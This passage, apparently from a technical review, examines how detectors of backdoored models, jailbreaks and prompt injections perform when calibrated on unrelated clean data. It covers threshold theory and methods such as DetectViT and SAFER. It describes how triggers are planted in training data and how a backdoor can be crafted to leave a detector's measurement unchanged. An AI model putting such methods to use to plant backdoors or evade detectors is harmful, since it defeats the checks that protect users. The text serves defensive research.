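# Out-of-distribution reference data in AI defences: does a detector calibrated on unrelated clean data still work?

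## What reference data does in a detector, and why it is often the wrong data

Attack detectors for AI models look for signs of tampering in a model or in the inputs people send it. Nearly all of them rely on some notion of what is normal. Defenders usually supply this through reference data, which are examples, presumed clean, used to build, fit or calibrate the detector. The obvious choice is in-distribution (ID) data, which comes from the same distribution as the protected model's training data. Defenders often have none, so they use out-of-distribution (OOD) data from elsewhere, such as photographs of plants for a model that sorts household objects, or public instructions for an email assistant. How much harm this substitution does depends largely on how the detector uses the data.

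### Backdoors, input detectors and model scanners

Suppose a company buys a model that recognises traffic signs. Before the sale, someone with access to the training images pasted a red polygon onto some pictures of stop signs and relabelled them as speed limit signs. The model classifies ordinary signs correctly, so it passes the buyer's accuracy tests, but it classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the polygon is on it. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, or trojan, and the polygon is its trigger.

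The example is close to real test material. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI, a research programme on such attacks, in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme's test team made the early image models. The team set a traffic sign against a street scene, added a polygon to some of the images and changed their labels. It often also put the polygon on signs of other classes and left those labels correct, so that the models would learn to confuse one particular sign with another instead of treating the polygon as a separate object. Over the whole programme, the team produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans.

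A defender can look for a backdoor with a model scanner or an input detector. A model scanner runs before the model is used and checks whether it contains a backdoor, generally without any triggered photographs, because the buyer has never seen one. An input detector runs while the model is in use and checks whether each photograph is an attack. Input detectors are also used with language models to detect two attacks that don't require tampering with the model: jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it would otherwise refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model has to process, such as an email.

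### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most detectors reduce each case to a number, the score, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set this out for jailbreak detectors in a notation that serves for other input detectors too. Let $s(x;R)$ be the score that a detector built with reference data $R$ gives to an input $x$. Let $C$ be the calibration set, meaning the reference data that the defender uses to choose the threshold, and let $\alpha$ be the share of clean inputs that the defender is willing to flag by mistake. The threshold is then

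$$\tau = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{\,s(x;R) : x \in C\,\}\big),$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value below which a share $1-\alpha$ of the calibration scores fall. With 200 calibration prompts and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold lands where about ten of the 200 prompts score above it.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean cases that a detector flags. The target FPR is the $\alpha$ in the formula, and the realised FPR is the share of clean cases flagged in use. The formula does not guarantee that the two match once the clean inputs change. Calibration transfer is the ability of a threshold to keep its target FPR through such a change. Small differences in the FPR matter because attacks are rare. A service that receives 100,000 harmless prompts a day will have 5,000 false alarms at an FPR of 5% and 1,000 at 1%, however few attacks arrive.

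The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags. Researchers often report the AUROC instead, which is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random clean case. It equals 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guesswork. Because it does not depend on the threshold, it is convenient for comparing scores but a poor guide to protection. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector called MTK on the language model Llama-2 against a family of jailbreaks that append an odd-looking suffix to a harmful request. The AUROC was 0.942, but with a threshold set on real users' prompts for a target FPR of 5%, the detector caught only 11.4% of the attacks. When they lowered the threshold so that the realised FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, it caught all of them. Most of the attack scores were bunched just below the first threshold, so a small shift was enough to catch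 them, and an unsuitable calibration set can shift the threshold by more than that.

A model scanner judges whole models, so its FPR is the share of clean models it flags. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, because a badly trained model that keeps mistaking one sign for another behaves much like a model with a trojan. Input detectors have a related weakness when the model they guard is clean. In *Prompting the Unseen*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured an AUROC of 0.81 for the input detector TeCo on a classifier with a simple patch backdoor, but only 0.45 on a clean classifier. A trigger presumably does little to a model that never learned it, and the low score means that the detector's alarms on a clean model fall on legitimate inputs more or less at random. The paper recommends scanning the model first and screening individual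 inputs only if the scan finds something and the model must stay in service.

### Four jobs for the same clean examples

Reference data affects a detector least when it only sets the threshold. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an input detector for image models, computes its scores from how a model distributes its attention over the picture, and uses 64 to 128 unrelated images only to set the score above which it flags an input. If those images are unsuitable, the threshold ends up in the wrong place, but the scores still rank inputs in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. A defender who later obtains better clean data can therefore repair the damage by resetting the threshold.

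Other detectors compute their scores from statistics of the reference data. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, run 200 clean prompts through a language model and record the mean and standard deviation of the change in its internal state from each layer to the next. A new prompt scores high if its changes lie many standard deviations from those means. The same prompts also supply the threshold and the correlations between layers. A mismatch can do more harm here. Dividing by the standard deviation gives great weight to any direction in which the reference prompts hardly vary, so a narrow set of prompts can make a harmless but different request look extreme. That request may then score higher than real attacks, in which case no threshold can flag those attacks without also flagging the request.

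A scanner may use clean examples as probe inputs and observe how the suspect model reacts to them. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) feeds a classifier images that belong to none of its classes and measures how far a small, deliberately chosen perturbation raises its confidence. The method depends on the images being foreign to the model, which partly reverses the usual worry about OOD data. It remains unclear which foreign images best distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

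Finally, a defender can use reference data to train comparison models. Huang, Chen and colleagues do this in *Prompting the Unseen* with a scanner called BProm. They train a small set of shadow models, some clean and some with a planted backdoor, and then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs. If the shadow models were trained on different data from the suspect model, the classifier may mistake that difference for a backdoor, or miss a real backdoor because of it.

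A detector can use reference data for several of these purposes, and the data for each can come from a different source. BProm trains its shadow models on a small reserved set of ID images, but queries them and the suspect model with images from another dataset. Some detectors also store known attacks alongside the clean examples. MTK, for example, compares every prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious ones. The claim that a detector "works with OOD data" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which parts of the detector received that data.

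### Three distributions that are easy to confuse

The terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" describe data by its relation to the model's training set, which often doesn't matter for setting a threshold. There are three sets of data to distinguish: the data the developers trained the model on, the reference data the defender has, and the clean inputs the detector will receive in use (the deployment distribution). For the buyer of the traffic-sign model, the training set might be images of sunny German streets, the reference set photographs of plants, and the deployment distribution dashboard camera images taken in British rain.

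The threshold formula uses the scores of the reference images, and the realised FPR depends on the scores of the clean dashboard images. The training set affects these scores only by shaping the model, which produces the internal signals that the detector scores. If clean plants and clean road signs receive similar scores, the plants will calibrate the detector well even though they have nothing to do with roads. The scores need to agree only near the threshold, at the upper end of the range, because that is where the formula takes its value.

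The false positive rate (FPR) is sensitive to differences between reference and deployment scores. Suppose clean deployment scores are normally distributed, and a defender sets the threshold three standard deviations above the mean of the reference scores. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, the detector flags about 0.13% of clean inputs. If the reference scores have the same spread but a mean one standard deviation too low, the threshold is only two standard deviations above the deployment mean, and the FPR rises to about 2.3%, roughly seventeen times the intended rate. If their mean is one standard deviation too high, false alarms almost vanish, but the detector misses any attack that scores between three and four standard deviations above the deployment mean. The second error is harder to notice, because a detector that raises few alarms appears to be working well.

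ID data can therefore calibrate a detector badly. Held-out images of sunny streets match the training set perfectly but may still score lower than images of rainy ones. Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar gap with language models when they applied thresholds set on curated instructions to real users' prompts. The other three jobs tie the reference data more closely to the model. A shadow model, for instance, is meant to imitate the suspect model, so similarity to the training set matters there.

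### Why defenders lack matched data

The assumption that defenders hold suitable clean data goes back to the beginnings of the field. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (first version 2019), distinguished defences that act before or during training, defences that act "in-flight" on each input, and defences that inspect a finished model. They worked on the third kind, arguing that the person with most reason to worry about a backdoor seldom has the training set. A firm may have outsourced the training, the user of a phone app receives only the classifier, and the owner of an old system may have lost the data years ago.

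Doing without the training set did not mean doing without matched data. Xiang and colleagues still gave the defender an independent collection of clean, labelled images from every class that the model recognises, and they considered this a modest requirement: if the developer of a dog-breed classifier trained it on database A, the defender could use database B. Their method shows why they needed it. For each pair of a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, it searches for the smallest perturbation $v$ that, when added to the clean images $D_s$ of the source class, makes the model $f$ assign at least a share $\pi$ of them (80%, for example) to the target class:

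$$\min_{v}\; d(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} \mathbf{1}\big(f(x+v)=t\big) \ge \pi .$$

Here $d(v)$ is the size of the perturbation and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In a clean model every such perturbation has to be fairly large. A backdoor creates a shortcut, so the perturbation for the attacked pair is unusually small.

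This design uses the clean images mainly as probes. The standard for "unusually small" comes from the suspect model's other class pairs. A model with ten classes has 90 ordered pairs, and a backdoor with a single target class can affect at most nine of them, so the method sets aside the nine smallest perturbations and estimates the normal range from the remaining 81. It then estimates the probability that a clean model would produce a perturbation at least as extreme as the most extreme of the 90. With a cut-off of 0.05 on that probability, the method should in principle wrongly flag 5% of clean models. The defender therefore needs no clean models for comparison. Xiang and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect defenders to have any, although TrojAI's call for proposals allowed contestants to use labelled example models.

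The defender cannot easily replace $D_s$, because a folder of plant photographs contains no stop signs to push towards "speed limit". The paper allows unlabelled images, which the defender can sort by the model's predictions, but only if the model's error rate on them is low. A traffic-sign model cannot classify plant photographs correctly, because none of its classes is a plant.

Some of the same researchers later treated this requirement as a problem. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) notes that many detectors of finished models need a small clean set from every class, either to reconstruct possible triggers or to train shadow networks, and that such samples can be rare or expensive. It introduces a detector that needs no clean samples. The requirement has persisted, however. *SCR* (2026), a method for finding poisoned examples in a training set, follows common practice in assuming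 that the defender has a small labelled clean set as well as the entire training set. This makes sense because the training set may be poisoned, so it can't serve as a trusted reference. Reese and colleagues note that developers of modern systems can no longer check every training example, especially when some come from the open internet.

Suitable reference data is widely scarce because many people use models trained by others. Huang, Li and colleagues point out that training large image models from scratch has become too costly for most users, who download a finished checkpoint (a file of trained weights) and know nothing of how it was produced. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), many publicly released models come with a description of the training set but not the raw data, while TrojAI supplied benign example images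 with each model. A defender who trains and tests on TrojAI therefore has benign images that someone who downloads a model may lack. *ArcGen* (2025), which concerns scanners that use comparison models, assumes that the defender cannot see the training data but knows its overall distribution.

Even with access to the developer's files, an operator would not know the deployment distribution. Min and colleagues ask for 200 clean examples from the traffic that the operator expects. The request is sensible, but before launch the operator has to predict that traffic. Users of a new assistant may write in other languages or paste in computer code that nobody planned for. A good sample also becomes less representative as the users and their habits change.

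### The range of substitutes

Defenders can choose substitutes ranging from nearly the right data to no data at all. Researchers divide the OOD substitutes into near-OOD data, which resembles the training data, and far-OOD data, which does not. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, Mirzaei and colleagues count a picture of a fish as near-OOD and a handwritten digit as far-OOD. They also make near-OOD images from ID ones by applying several harsh distortions in a row, which destroy the content but keep much of the visual texture.

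In the most extreme cases, the defender generates the reference data or uses none. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a scanner that has the suspect language model generate text without a prompt, in the hope that it will repeat poisoned examples memorised in training. The defender in *DEFUSE* (2026) knows nothing about an image encoder's training data and relies on both public image generators and large internet collections. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), the defender has no samples of any kind but knows the model's architecture and sends queries directly to its final part.

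| Source, from most to least like the training data | Example | What the defender must have |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ID data | 1%, 5% or 10% of the test set that belongs to the model's dataset, in BProm | Some of the model's own dataset |
| Heavily altered ID data | Distorted clean images, in the work of Mirzaei and colleagues | A few ID images |
| Similar public dataset | A second dog-breed database, suggested by Xiang and colleagues | Knowledge of the task and its classes |
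| Unrelated dataset | Photographs of food, flowers or pets, in DetectViT | Any clean inputs in the right format |
| Synthetic data | Text that the suspect model generates | A generator, or the suspect model |
| None | A search that starts from random patterns, by Wang and colleagues | Only the model |

The table orders reference data by similarity to the training data, but more similar data is not better for every job. Last month's harmless traffic from the same system has no fixed place in the order, because it may look nothing like the training set. That traffic could still be better than a held-out slice of the training distribution for setting an alarm threshold, provided it contains few undetected attacks.

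## What theory guarantees when reference and deployment data differ

A detector can keep its target false positive rate (FPR) with any score if the calibration data and the clean deployment inputs come from the same source. If the sources differ, the FPR rises or falls by an amount that depends on how the two sets of scores differ near the threshold. Neither result guarantees a limit on how many attacks the detector misses, which would require assumptions about the attacks as well as clean data.

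### A guarantee that holds for any score

The guarantee relies on exchangeability. Scores are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, as with independent draws from one distribution. Suppose a defender has 200 calibration prompts and receives a new clean prompt from the same source. Ignoring ties, the new prompt's score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. If the detector flags a prompt only when its score is in the top ten, it flags this one with probability 10/201, just under 5%.

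Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, generalises this argument. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to language models that screen emails for phishing and spam. For each new email, they count how many of the $n$ calibration scores are at least as high as its own. If there are $k$ of them, the email's p-value is

$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+1},$$

and the detector flags the email if $p\le\alpha$. The FPR is then at most $\alpha$, provided that the scores are exchangeable and the defender fixed the scoring function before calibrating.

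The proof uses only ranks, so the FPR guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the score. A detector that gives every input a random number also keeps its target FPR of $\alpha$, but it catches only a share $\alpha$ of the attacks. Bista and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that each email was phishing. With a target FPR of 1%, an ordinary threshold tuned on validation emails produced an actual FPR of 4.0%. Conformal calibration on 2,000 legitimate emails cut this to 0.8%, but the TPR fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, the TPR fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. The two models returned only eleven and ten distinct scores, respectively, so moving the threshold by one step could make the detector miss many more attacks.

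The guarantee holds for any fixed score, so a defender can build the score from unrelated data. A detector built from plant photographs will keep its target FPR on road signs if the defender calibrates it on separate images that match the deployment distribution. If the plant photographs are a poor choice, the detector will miss attacks rather than raise more false alarms.

### The error from a small calibration set

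The figure of just under 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that the defender might have drawn. An unlucky set can leave the threshold too low for as long as the detector runs. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits this error. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a clean score from the reference source is at most $t$, and let $\hat F_n(t)$ be the share of the $n$ calibration scores that are at most $t$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

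$$\sup_t\,|\hat F_n(t)-F(t)|\;\le\;\varepsilon_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For $\delta=5\%$, $\varepsilon_n$ is 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 scores and 9.6 points with 200. The inequality covers every threshold at once, so it is loose for any single one. If a defender sets the threshold at the 50th highest of 1,000 continuous scores, the realised FPR averages 5% with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. A target FPR of 1% also requires at least 99 scores.

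### The error from a mismatch

Now let $G(t)$ be the probability that a clean deployment score is at most $t$. The realised FPR at threshold $\tau$ is

$$1-G(\tau)=\underbrace{1-F(\tau)}_{\text{FPR on the reference source}}+\underbrace{F(\tau)-G(\tau)}_{\text{error from the mismatch}} .$$

If the defender uses the plain quantile threshold, the DKW inequality bounds the first part by about $\alpha+\varepsilon_n$. More reference data shrinks $\varepsilon_n$ but does not reduce the mismatch, so a million plant photographs can be as misleading as a thousand. The mismatch can raise or lower the realised FPR, which falls below the target if clean deployment inputs exceed the threshold less often than reference inputs do.

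A defender who doesn't know the gap between $F$ and $G$ at the threshold can use the largest gap at any score, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) proves that this distance limits the average error from the mismatch when scores are independent and continuous. Earlier results, such as those in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), used the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

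The older bound, based on total variation distance, can be far too pessimistic. Paul and Kuchibhotla give an example in which the calibration scores sit at evenly spaced fixed points between 0 and 1, while the deployment score is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The total variation distance is 1 because a deployment score almost never lands exactly on one of the points, so the older bound allows any error. But as the number of points grows, the two sets of scores give nearly the same threshold, and the newer bound on the error shrinks towards zero.

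The same applies to OOD reference data. Images of plants and road signs are easy to tell apart, so the total variation distance between the two sets is close to 1, but a detector's scores may still have the same distribution on both. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) makes this point for any detector that first reduces a prompt to a simpler representation. If two sources have the same distribution after that step, all their scores and p-values do too.

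Defenders still need some knowledge of the deployment inputs because, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes, no method can guarantee its error rate for arbitrary new data. If they know how the deployment inputs differ, they can give more weight to the reference examples that resemble those inputs. The main condition for this weighting, stated in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), is that every kind of input found in deployment must have some chance of appearing in the reference data. A reference set of plant photographs fails this condition for a traffic-sign model because it contains no road signs to weight more heavily.

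Even when the condition holds, the weights may be wrong. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proposes comparing the weighted reference scores with a small labelled sample from deployment, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This check is worth doing but coarse. With 100 deployment inputs and a very large unweighted reference set, the two cumulative distributions must differ by about 14 percentage points somewhere for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. A gap of two points at the threshold would triple an FPR of 1%, and the test would probably miss it.

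### A worked example

Suppose reference scores follow a standard normal distribution and the defender sets the threshold at 3. The expected FPR is 0.135%. If clean deployment scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above their mean, and the realised FPR is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{3-1}{1.5}\right)\approx 9.1\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A service that receives 100,000 harmless prompts a day would have about 9,100 false alarms instead of 135. The gap between the two distribution functions is 9 points at the threshold but 34 points at its widest, near a score of 0.9. A bound based on the widest gap would therefore allow an FPR of about 34%, nearly four times the true figure.

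Reference data that is too varied causes the opposite error. Suppose clean deployment scores are standard normal and attack scores are normal with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3 catches 97.7% of attacks. If the reference scores are twice as spread out as the clean deployment scores, the same quantile puts the threshold at 6, and the TPR falls to 15.9%. Only about one clean input in a billion then triggers an alarm.

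| Clean deployment scores (mean, standard deviation) | Reference scores (mean, standard deviation) | Threshold | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 3 | 0.135% | 97.7% | 0.9998 |
| 1, 1.5 | 0, 1 | 3 | 9.1% | 97.7% | 0.987 |
| 1, 1.5 | 1, 1.5 | 5.5 | 0.135% | 30.9% | 0.987 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 6 | about 0.0000001% | 15.9% | 0.9998 |

Better calibration data fully corrects the overly high threshold, lowering it from 6 to 3. It helps less when the deployment traffic has changed. A threshold of 5.5 restores the target FPR for the shifted traffic, but even with perfect reference data it catches only 30.9% of attacks, because clean and attack scores now overlap more.

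The table also shows that AUROC doesn't reflect calibration errors, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. AUROC stays at 0.9998 while the TPR drops from 97.7% to 15.9%. It falls to 0.987 in the other rows only because the clean deployment scores have changed.

AUROC can change if the reference data defines the score. Shifting or rescaling every score by the same amount doesn't change AUROC, because the order stays the same, but different reference data can change the order. Suppose a detector divides the squared distance from the reference mean by the reference variance for each of two features, A and B, and adds the results. In clean traffic, A has a standard deviation of 1 and B has a standard deviation of 3. A harmless request lies 3 units from the mean on B, and an attack lies 4 units away on A. With matched reference data, the request scores $9/9=1$ and the attack scores $16/1=16$.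 With a narrow reference set in which B has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the request scores $9/0.25=36$ and the attack still scores 16. AUROC falls if the order reverses like this for enough pairs of harmless requests and attacks.

### Xian and colleagues' framework

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, use this theory to build a backdoor input detector with a guaranteed FPR. The defender chooses a target $\alpha$ and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee may fail, scores $n$ clean validation inputs, and sets the threshold $\lambda$ so that

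$$\hat F_n(\lambda)=1-\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The square root is the DKW error $\varepsilon_n$, added as a safety margin. For a clean test input $X$ from the same source, it follows that

$$P\big(s(X)\ge\lambda\big)=1-F(\lambda)\le 1-\hat F_n(\lambda)+\varepsilon_n=\alpha$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of validation set.

With the paper's default of 1,000 validation inputs and $\alpha=\delta=5\%$, the margin allows only about seven validation inputs to score above the threshold, where an ordinary quantile would allow fifty. For a target of 1%, the margin is larger than the target, so the framework uses the highest validation score as the threshold and the theorem no longer applies. A defender would need more than 18,000 clean inputs for the theorem to apply at that target.

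Xian and colleagues assume that the validation inputs (the reference data) and the clean test inputs (the deployment data) are independent draws from the distribution of the clean training data. Their proof requires only that reference and deployment scores agree, which is a weaker condition. If the scores disagree, the bound becomes $\alpha+F(\lambda)-G(\lambda)$, and the safety margin covers only mismatches smaller than the margin.

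The theorem covers any suitable score, and the recommended one is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from the mean of the validation features, adjusting for the features' variances and correlations. The same validation inputs supply the mean, the covariance matrix and the threshold, which can break exchangeability even when validation and deployment data come from the same distribution. With 1,000 normally distributed inputs and 512 features, the size of the relevant layer in a standard ResNet-18 image classifier, the validation inputs have an average squared distance of about 511 from their own mean. New clean inputs from the same distribution average about 1,053, because the covariance matrix fits the validation inputs too closely. A threshold set on the validation scores would therefore flag practically every new clean input.

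Xian and colleagues reduce this problem by shrinking the covariance matrix $S$ towards one with equal variance in all $d$ directions:

$$M_\beta=(1-\beta)S+\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S)}{d}\,I .$$

They choose $\beta$ by splitting the validation set and checking that both parts have similar scores, which gave 0.5 for images and 0.7 for text. Shrinkage also gives some protection against a narrow reference set. In the example with features A and B, $\beta=0.5$ cuts the harmless request's score from 36 to 20.6, still just above the attack's 19.7. With $\beta=0.7$, the harmless request scores 17.6 and the attack scores 21.7, so the attack again ranks higher.

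A cleaner solution is to use separate data for each step. *IDEA* (2026), a backdoor detector for agents that operate apps through their screens, splits its clean data so that the sets for fitting the score, setting the threshold and testing share no apps. This leaves less data for each step, but the test then also measures how well the threshold works on unfamiliar apps.

In Xian and colleagues' experiments, the realised FPR closely followed the target for ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The plots cover targets from 0 to 100%, so it is hard to judge from them how well the method meets the very low rates that a busy service needs. AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.71 to 0.99 on GTSRB. The validation data matched the test data, so these results support the theorem only when its assumptions hold. *RPP* (2026), a more recent method for detecting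 poisoned samples, also assumes that the benign calibration data come from the test distribution, and bounds the FPR by $\alpha+1/(n+1)$ in that case.

### Controlling missed backdoors instead

A detector can meet its FPR target and still miss every attack. *SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result close to this from a test of Xian and colleagues' method on a news classifier with a rare-word trigger. One input in five was backdoored. The method accepted 95.2% of the clean inputs, but 20.8% of all the inputs it accepted were backdoored. This is the share expected if it accepted every backdoored input, because $0.2/(0.2+0.8\times0.952)=0.208$.

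Hu and colleagues therefore control the false acceptance rate (FAR), which they formally define as the expected share of accepted inputs that are backdoored. This differs from the share of attacks that the detector misses. If 1% of traffic is backdoored, a detector that accepts everything has an FAR of 1% and would meet a 10% target without detecting any attacks.

Their method, SAFER, needs a clean calibration set and an unlabelled batch of real inputs, some of which may be backdoored. For an input with score $w$, it estimates the probability that the input is clean as

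$$L(w)=\frac{\pi\,\rho_{\text{clean}}(w)}{\rho_{\text{mix}}(w)},$$

where $\pi$ is the clean share of the batch, $\rho_{\text{clean}}$ is the density of clean scores and $\rho_{\text{mix}}$ is the density of all scores in the batch. The calibration set supplies $\rho_{\text{clean}}$, the batch supplies $\rho_{\text{mix}}$, and a comparison of the two gives $\pi$. SAFER then accepts inputs in descending order of $L$ for as long as the average of $1-L$ among those accepted stays within the target.

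On the same news classifier, with the same kind of score and a target FAR of 10%, SAFER had an FAR of 7.9% and accepted 88.4% of clean inputs. These figures imply that it caught about 70% of the attacks. It can do this because it detects an excess of inputs at any score, whereas a threshold uses only the top of the range. Across 24 combinations of dataset, attack and score for the language model BERT, SAFER met the target in 20, and its highest FAR was 11.7%.

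The guarantee is asymptotic, so the error disappears only as both the calibration set and the batch grow. It also assumes smooth score distributions and a clear separation between backdoored scores and the most ordinary clean ones. Above all, it assumes that the calibration set matches the clean part of the batch. Suppose 80% of a batch is clean, and the density at some score is 0.01 for clean inputs and 0.10 for the whole batch. The correct value of $L$ is 0.08, so inputs with that score are probably attacks. If unrelated reference data has a density of 0.10 there, and the estimate of $\pi$ doesn't change, $L$ becomes 0.8 and SAFER treats the same inputs as probably clean. If the reference density is too low instead, SAFER can reject a new kind of harmless request as a likely attack. Mismatched data can therefore undermine the FAR guarantee, as it does an FPR guarantee.

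*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits missed backdoors more directly. Its method, CASCADE, searches a training set for poisoned pairs of images and captions. It assumes each pair is poisoned and clears it only if its caption differs enough from those in a reference set of poisoned pairs. If the pair and the reference set are exchangeable, the probability of clearing a poisoned pair is at most the chosen level. This step needs poisoned rather than clean reference data, which defenders rarely have, so CASCADE uses the pairs whose images and captions agree least. Its false positive rate averaged 5.8% when it caught every poisoned pair. Exchangeability is a strong assumption here, because the most blatant cases may not represent the subtle ones that remain.

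### Why clean data cannot define a backdoor

These guarantees all assume that a backdoor affects the score. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that the data alone does not ensure this. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these images tended to classify other objects as cats when the image included a hat. The altered photographs were plausible and correctly labelled, so a detector that removed them would also have to remove genuine photographs of cats in hats.

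Some backdoors arise without an attacker. For example, ImageNet models associate tennis balls with the class "tennis ball" so strongly that adding a ball to another picture can change the prediction. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a trigger is just another feature of the data, and that every defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the model's internal features, and others assume that the trigger is small. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on examples that have it. They reason that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's trigger.

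The argument concerns a defender who has only the suspect training set. A trusted sample from the same source would show how often cats wore hats before the attack, which photographs of plants cannot do. But even a matched sample would not expose the tennis ball, because it is part of the clean data too.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that even perfect knowledge of the clean distribution is not enough to detect every possible backdoor. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, for any detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than chance. With finitely many possible inputs, detection requires a minimum training set size, which for CIFAR-10-sized images and a 10% error rate is more than $10^{3697}$ examples under the paper's settings.

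A simple case shows where such numbers come from. Suppose clean images are random draws from all possible arrangements of pixels, and the attacker draws from a secret 0.1% of them. Both sets look like noise, and a defender cannot tell them apart until images start to repeat. The bound does not depend on how many clean samples the defender has. Unrelated data cannot help either, because even a defender who knew the clean distribution exactly and added any number of plant photographs would still fail.

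Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can work in specific settings. They also show that a defender with the training set and enough matched clean samples can do almost as well as one who knows both the clean and backdoor distributions, provided the possible distributions are restricted enough for OOD detection to be learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that some such restriction is necessary. Matched data has an advantage in these settings because it shows what the clean distribution looks like.

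Using unrelated data can only be justified by how attacks affect the model. If triggers make a model's answers unusually stable, for example, plant photographs may show how stable its answers normally are, even though they reveal nothing about road signs. Guarantees for scanners that use unrelated images as probes, such as those of Mirzaei and colleagues, also need assumptions about the model or the attack. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Pichler and colleagues do this to a detector that measures data along a single direction. Their backdoor changes the classifier's decisions but does not change the distribution of that measurement. The detector found nothing unusual in a sample of 150 training examples, about half of them backdoored, even though it was given the exact clean distribution.

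## Swapping the calibration images of a backdoor input detector

DetectViT, the image detector by Huang and colleagues, is based on the idea that a trigger distorts how an image model spreads its attention over a picture. Clean photographs of anything may therefore show what undistorted attention looks like. To test this, its developers set the alarm thresholds with each of seven unrelated image sets, keeping the models, attacks and scores fixed. The detector still caught most attacks with every set, but with 128 calibration images its actual false positive rate ranged from 0.16% to 13.73%.

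### Two scores from attention heads

DetectViT works on vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and pass information between them through a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns a weight to every patch. Many of these models also have a CLS token, an extra element that gathers information from the patches to summarise the whole picture. DetectViT uses only the weights that link the CLS token to the patches. Let $a^{(\ell,h)}$ be the list of those weights for head $h$ in layer $\ell$, rescaled to sum to 1 over the $N$ patches.

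On a clean picture, different heads usually look at different places. A conspicuous trigger, such as a small patch with an optimised pattern, tends to pull them all to the same spot. DetectViT measures this with the cosine similarity between two heads,

$$\mathrm{sim}^{(\ell)}(h,h')=\frac{a^{(\ell,h)}\cdot a^{(\ell,h')}}{\lVert a^{(\ell,h)}\rVert\,\lVert a^{(\ell,h')}\rVert},$$

which is 1 if the heads weight the patches identically and 0 if they have no patch in common. The consistency score averages this over all pairs of the $H$ heads in a layer and keeps the highest layer average:

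$$S_{\text{cons}}=\max_{\ell}\;\frac{1}{\binom{H}{2}}\sum_{h<h'}\mathrm{sim}^{(\ell)}(h,h').$$

A faint pattern blended over the whole picture has a different effect. Some heads spread their attention over nearly all of it, while others fix on its few most salient patches. DetectViT measures the spread of each head by its entropy,

$$E^{(\ell,h)}=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i^{(\ell,h)}\ln a_i^{(\ell,h)},$$

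which is 0 when a head looks at a single patch and $\ln N$ when it weights all patches equally. The entropy variance score is the largest variance across heads found in any layer:

$$S_{\text{var}}=\max_{\ell}\;\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(E^{(\ell,h)}-\bar E^{(\ell)}\big)^2 ,$$

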